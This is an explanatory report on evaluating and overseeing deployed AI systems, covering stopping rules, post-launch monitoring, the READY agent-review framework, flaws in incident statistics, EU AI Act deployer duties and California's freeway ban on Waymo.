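A stopping rule specifies which result halts the release, who may halt it and how they restore the previous version. Without one, people tend to explain away a bad result when a launch date is near. One confirmed case of severe harm may be enough to stop a release, but the rule for common faults needs to allow for chance. If a company tests each week's results separately and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten weeks (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

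A small release, such as a pilot, may never produce a queue for reviewers. A company can reduce this problem by releasing the system to all users at one site and having only that site's reviewers check it.

### Monitoring after launch

Monitoring has to find failures that earlier tests missed and those that begin later. Some signs appear immediately, such as changes in the inputs, the number of alerts or the response time. The outcomes needed to check whether the model was right may not be known for months, and the deployment may have changed them. For example, a sepsis alert can prompt clinicians to place the orders that are used to define a case of sepsis.

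When reviewers overrule a model less often, it can mean either that the model has improved or that they have stopped looking carefully. A deployer can find out which by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them. The deployer should also have someone recheck a random sample of outputs that the system or its reviewers accepted, because complaints and corrections reveal only the errors that somebody noticed.

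Small samples are slow to reveal a change in the error rate. If reviewers check 200 accepted outputs a week, they will find about two errors when the error rate is 1% and about four if it doubles. A difference that small often arises by chance. Over ten weeks, the expected totals are 20 and 40, a difference that would rarely arise by chance, but by then the fault has lasted more than two months.

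Lin and colleagues add that a deployer must decide before launch what to record. If nobody logs how many cases the system handled, what kind they were and the conditions it worked under, this information may be impossible to reconstruct later, and the deployer will have a list of failures with nothing to compare it to.

### READY

Most of these methods test one part of a deployment at a time. READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) assesses the agent and its reviewers together in one figure. It was proposed in 2026 by Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers.

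The deployer first states what counts as success, how reliable the whole arrangement must be and what a review costs. The agent then works through a set of representative cases. READY uses half of the cases to find the cheapest rule for deciding which outputs go to a person, then applies that rule unchanged to the other half. The arrangement qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability reaches the target, so it can't qualify on a good estimate from too little evidence. The resulting profile gives the reliability, the share of cases that people review, the cost and the assumptions behind them.

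Chatrath and colleagues tested a rule that sent a case to a person if the agent's stated confidence was too low. They tried it with 16 systems on their 750 clinical audit questions, with a target of 76%.

| System | Accuracy alone | Share sent to review | Lowest reviewer success rate that still qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% |
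| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 76.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | Did not qualify |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but in 10,000 audits GPT-5.4 would need 3,920 reviews and Claude Sonnet 5 would need 2,960. Sonnet's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported only five levels of confidence, which left no usable threshold, so people would have to review everything. GLM-5.2 needed the least review, and its estimated reliability of 76.2% was just above the target, but it failed because the lower end of its interval, 72.5%, was below the target.

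Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified on the assumption that reviewers succeed 90% of the time. If the true rate were 75%, only five would qualify, so a hospital should measure its own reviewers' success rate before relying on any row of the table.

READY has been tried once, on saved records and not in a live deployment. The trial did not cover arrangements in which a person steps in while the agent is working. Testing these takes a new run for each intervention rule, because stepping in changes what the agent does next. Chatrath and colleagues say that a result holds only for the kind of cases and the version of the agent tested. The deployer has to run the cases again if the developer changes the agent, but can recalculate from the saved results if only its own target or its estimate of review costs changes.

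### Why incident reports and surveys give no failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. Incident databases usually include only some of the failures and seldom record the number of opportunities.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires makers and operators of automated cars to report crashes, so its crash reports are better than most. Lin and colleagues note that early reports may be incomplete or unverified, that several reports may describe the same crash, and that some companies learn more than others about what happened. The reports also don't include how far each company's cars drove.

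*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, describes 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. About 22% were serious enough that a human driver would probably have had to report them to the police. Of these more serious crashes, 89 involved Waymo, 50 Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies. These counts can't be used to compare the companies' safety, because only Waymo's mileage was available and the researchers could not calculate crash rates for the others. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that the researchers found 1.28 such crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

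Companies' test results may not be comparable even when their mileage is known. California long required companies to report how many miles their test cars drove and how often the automation disengaged. But each company chose its own roads and conditions, so one that tested on quiet streets could report fewer disengagements per mile even if its car was worse.

Public databases of AI incidents depend largely on press reports, which over-represent famous products and dramatic harms. If one chatbot has 40 reports from 100 million uses and another has four from one million, the second has ten times as many reports per use. Using these figures to compare failure rates assumes that the press reports the same share of failures for both.

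Surveys of companies have a different denominator problem, because they count companies rather than cases. A company that handles a million cases a year with an error rate of one in 100,000 will almost certainly have a failure to report. A company that handles 100 cases with an error rate of one in 200 has a 61% chance of having none, although its error rate is 500 times higher. Companies that monitor carefully also find more failures, so they look worse.

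Incident reports are still useful for finding out what kinds of failure occur. A deployer can learn from one well-described accident that its own deployment has the same weakness, however common or rare such accidents are.

### The evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" to prevent people from drawing conclusions that the data can't support. It is a statement, written before anyone interprets the data, of how the evidence relates to a claim. It is not a legal agreement.

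The statement has to define the ability the claim is about and explain why the recorded events measure it. It must also specify the opportunities to fail, such as miles or patients, and the users, places and conditions the claim covers. It must describe how events enter the data, who controls the data and how the evaluator chose the comparison. For instance, a hospital that reports fewer sepsis deaths after installing an alarm would have to say whether it had also changed how it records sepsis.

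Lin and colleagues worked out the contract from automated driving and have not tried it on an actual evaluation, so nobody knows whether it would lead people to make better decisions. It can also be hard to satisfy. Severe crashes are so rare that demonstrating a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles, which few companies have driven.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on both the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include many that affect hiring, credit, public benefits or emergency medical triage, and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. A coding agent like the one at PocketOS would normally fall outside this group.

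Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice signs of malfunction, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 sets out what the deployer must do.

| Deployer's duty | Failure it addresses | What the deployer still has to decide |
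|---|---|---|
| Follow the developer's instructions | Use in unsuitable conditions | What to do where the instructions are silent |
| Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need | Reviewers who can't judge or overrule the output | How many reviewers it needs, and what catch rate is enough |
| Keep the input data it controls relevant and representative | Poor or unfamiliar inputs | How to check them |
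| Monitor the system, and suspend it and report if it presents a serious risk | Failures that appear after launch | Which results trigger a suspension |
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months | Failures that nobody can reconstruct | What else to record, such as reviewers' decisions |

Employers must also tell workers before using such a system at the workplace. A breach of Article 26 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

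None of this applies yet. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year, partly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were not ready. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists by purpose, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Several of these duties address failures documented in trials and incidents, and the duty to give reviewers authority would matter in a case like naviHealth's. But neither article requires anyone to measure whether oversight works. A deployer could appoint trained reviewers with full authority who catch only 40% of the errors, and it would be hard to identify a requirement it had broken. This is close to Green's objection to oversight rules. A regulator might interpret "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring evidence that oversight works,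 and the standards could make that requirement explicit. Planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch would be one inexpensive way to provide that evidence.

### California's freeway restriction

A regulator can also limit where a system may operate. California already issues driverless car companies permits that cover an "operational design domain", meaning the places and conditions in which their cars may drive. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* refers to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) expanding Waymo's domain in November 2025 to include more of Northern and Southern California.

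On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". On 5 November three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (dates from Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department had already imposed restrictions and corrective measures after similar incidents on 18 May. In June Waymo filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen such incursions.

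Waymo's service on city streets continued. The company said that no collision occurred on Route 101 and nobody was hurt. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo also paused freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority, to evaluate its performance.

The headline of Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) contrasts the restriction with the company's strong safety record. Waymo calculates that over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The human figure includes an upward adjustment for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without it, the reduction would be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag opened were also 82%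 less common. Waymo did not adjust the human figure for those because no estimate exists of how many go unreported.

The IIHS study, which Waymo did not conduct, supports the general result. It found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers for 2021 to 2024. The exception was Austin, where Waymo's rate was higher, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). This is probably because Waymo had driven very few miles there, since it opened its Austin service to the public only in 2025. Waymo's newer figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in the city.

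Lin and colleagues' contract would first specify what the 82% covers. Waymo states that its comparison covers surface streets, that the human benchmark excludes freeways, and that it has not yet driven enough freeway miles for a separate comparison. The figure is therefore good evidence about city driving but hardly any about freeways. The Route 101 incident would not affect the figure even if freeways were included, because a car that enters a closure without hitting anyone is not counted as a crash.

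A good total can hide one bad setting. The city rates below are Waymo's, and the freeway rates are invented.

| | Miles | Driverless cars: injury crashes | Human drivers: injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 95 million | 64 | 358 |
| Freeways | 5 million | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 100 million | 79 | 363 |

The driverless cars have 78% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in total, but three times as many on freeways. Barring them from freeways would prevent ten crashes if their passengers switched to human drivers on the same roads, but a regulator who looked only at the total would see no reason to do so.

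The same arithmetic can also support allowing Waymo's cars on freeways. If they crashed there half as often as human drivers do, a ban would cause injuries by sending passengers back to human drivers. Some passengers might instead take a longer driverless trip through city streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians. The DMV has not published a crash rate for Waymo's freeway driving, or the number of work zones its cars passed safely. Human drivers enter work zones too, and we can't tell from the incidents alone whether Waymo's cars do so more often.

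The case for the restriction is still stronger. The failures recurred after Waymo had tried to correct them, which is evidence that the correction was inadequate, even without a failure rate. They endangered people working on foot, who had no say in the risk. All the cars run similar software, so one fault can send several of them into the same closure, as happened near Burlingame. Restricting only freeway driving also keeps almost all of the benefit on city streets, whereas suspending the whole service would have sent those passengers back to human drivers, who have more crashes there.

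To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The weak point is that the public conditions include no number for reliability, and Potter reports no timetable. The conditions could include a number. For example, if Waymo's supervised test cars passed 300 varied work zones without trying to enter one, the rule of three would put the rate of such errors below 1%. The DMV would then have to decide whether 1% was low enough, ideally by comparing it with human drivers.

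The episode also shows that staged release does not prevent every failure. Waymo's cars had driven on California highways for years before the company offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to a company spokesperson quoted by Paoletto, but they still failed in work zones in 2026.

### What deployers need from developers

A deployer can run all these tests and still lack facts that only the developer has. It needs to know which cases the developer tested and how the developer defined a correct answer. The definition used for the first Epic sepsis model probably explains much of the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's. A deployer also needs to know which inputs the model uses, where it performs badly and how often its safeguards fail. Cursor does not publish that failure rate for its reviewing model.

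Information about changes to a model is just as important, because a catch rate, a threshold or a READY profile describes only one version. For example, a company that had tested its own use of ChatGPT had no reason to test it again before the April 2025 update, which was unannounced.

Developers have reasons to withhold such information, since some of it helps competitors and some could help a customer sue. A developer also can't know how a model will perform with each customer's cameras, patients or staff. Lin and colleagues note that the company operating a system usually has both the best data on its failures and the most to gain from a favourable result. They recommend outside audits, openness about definitions and methods, and controlled access to data that the company can't publish. Such openness can make outside analysis possible. IIHS, for example, could not have calculated a crash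 rate without Waymo's mileage figures.

The AI Act will require some of this disclosure. Under Article 13, which applies from the same postponed dates, the instructions for a high-risk system must state its accuracy, the circumstances that may make it unsafe and the oversight it needs. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give technical information to companies that build products on them. A hospital or shop that buys the finished product is not entitled to that information and depends on what the product's maker passes on.

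Until then, the main way to get it is through the sales contract. A deployer can ask for notice before a model changes, the right to keep the old version while it tests the new one, reports of failures at other customers, and permission to publish its own results. A large bank may get these terms, but a clinic with 20 staff probably won't. The clinic can still use results that others publish, as hospitals now can with the four-site study of Epic's second model.
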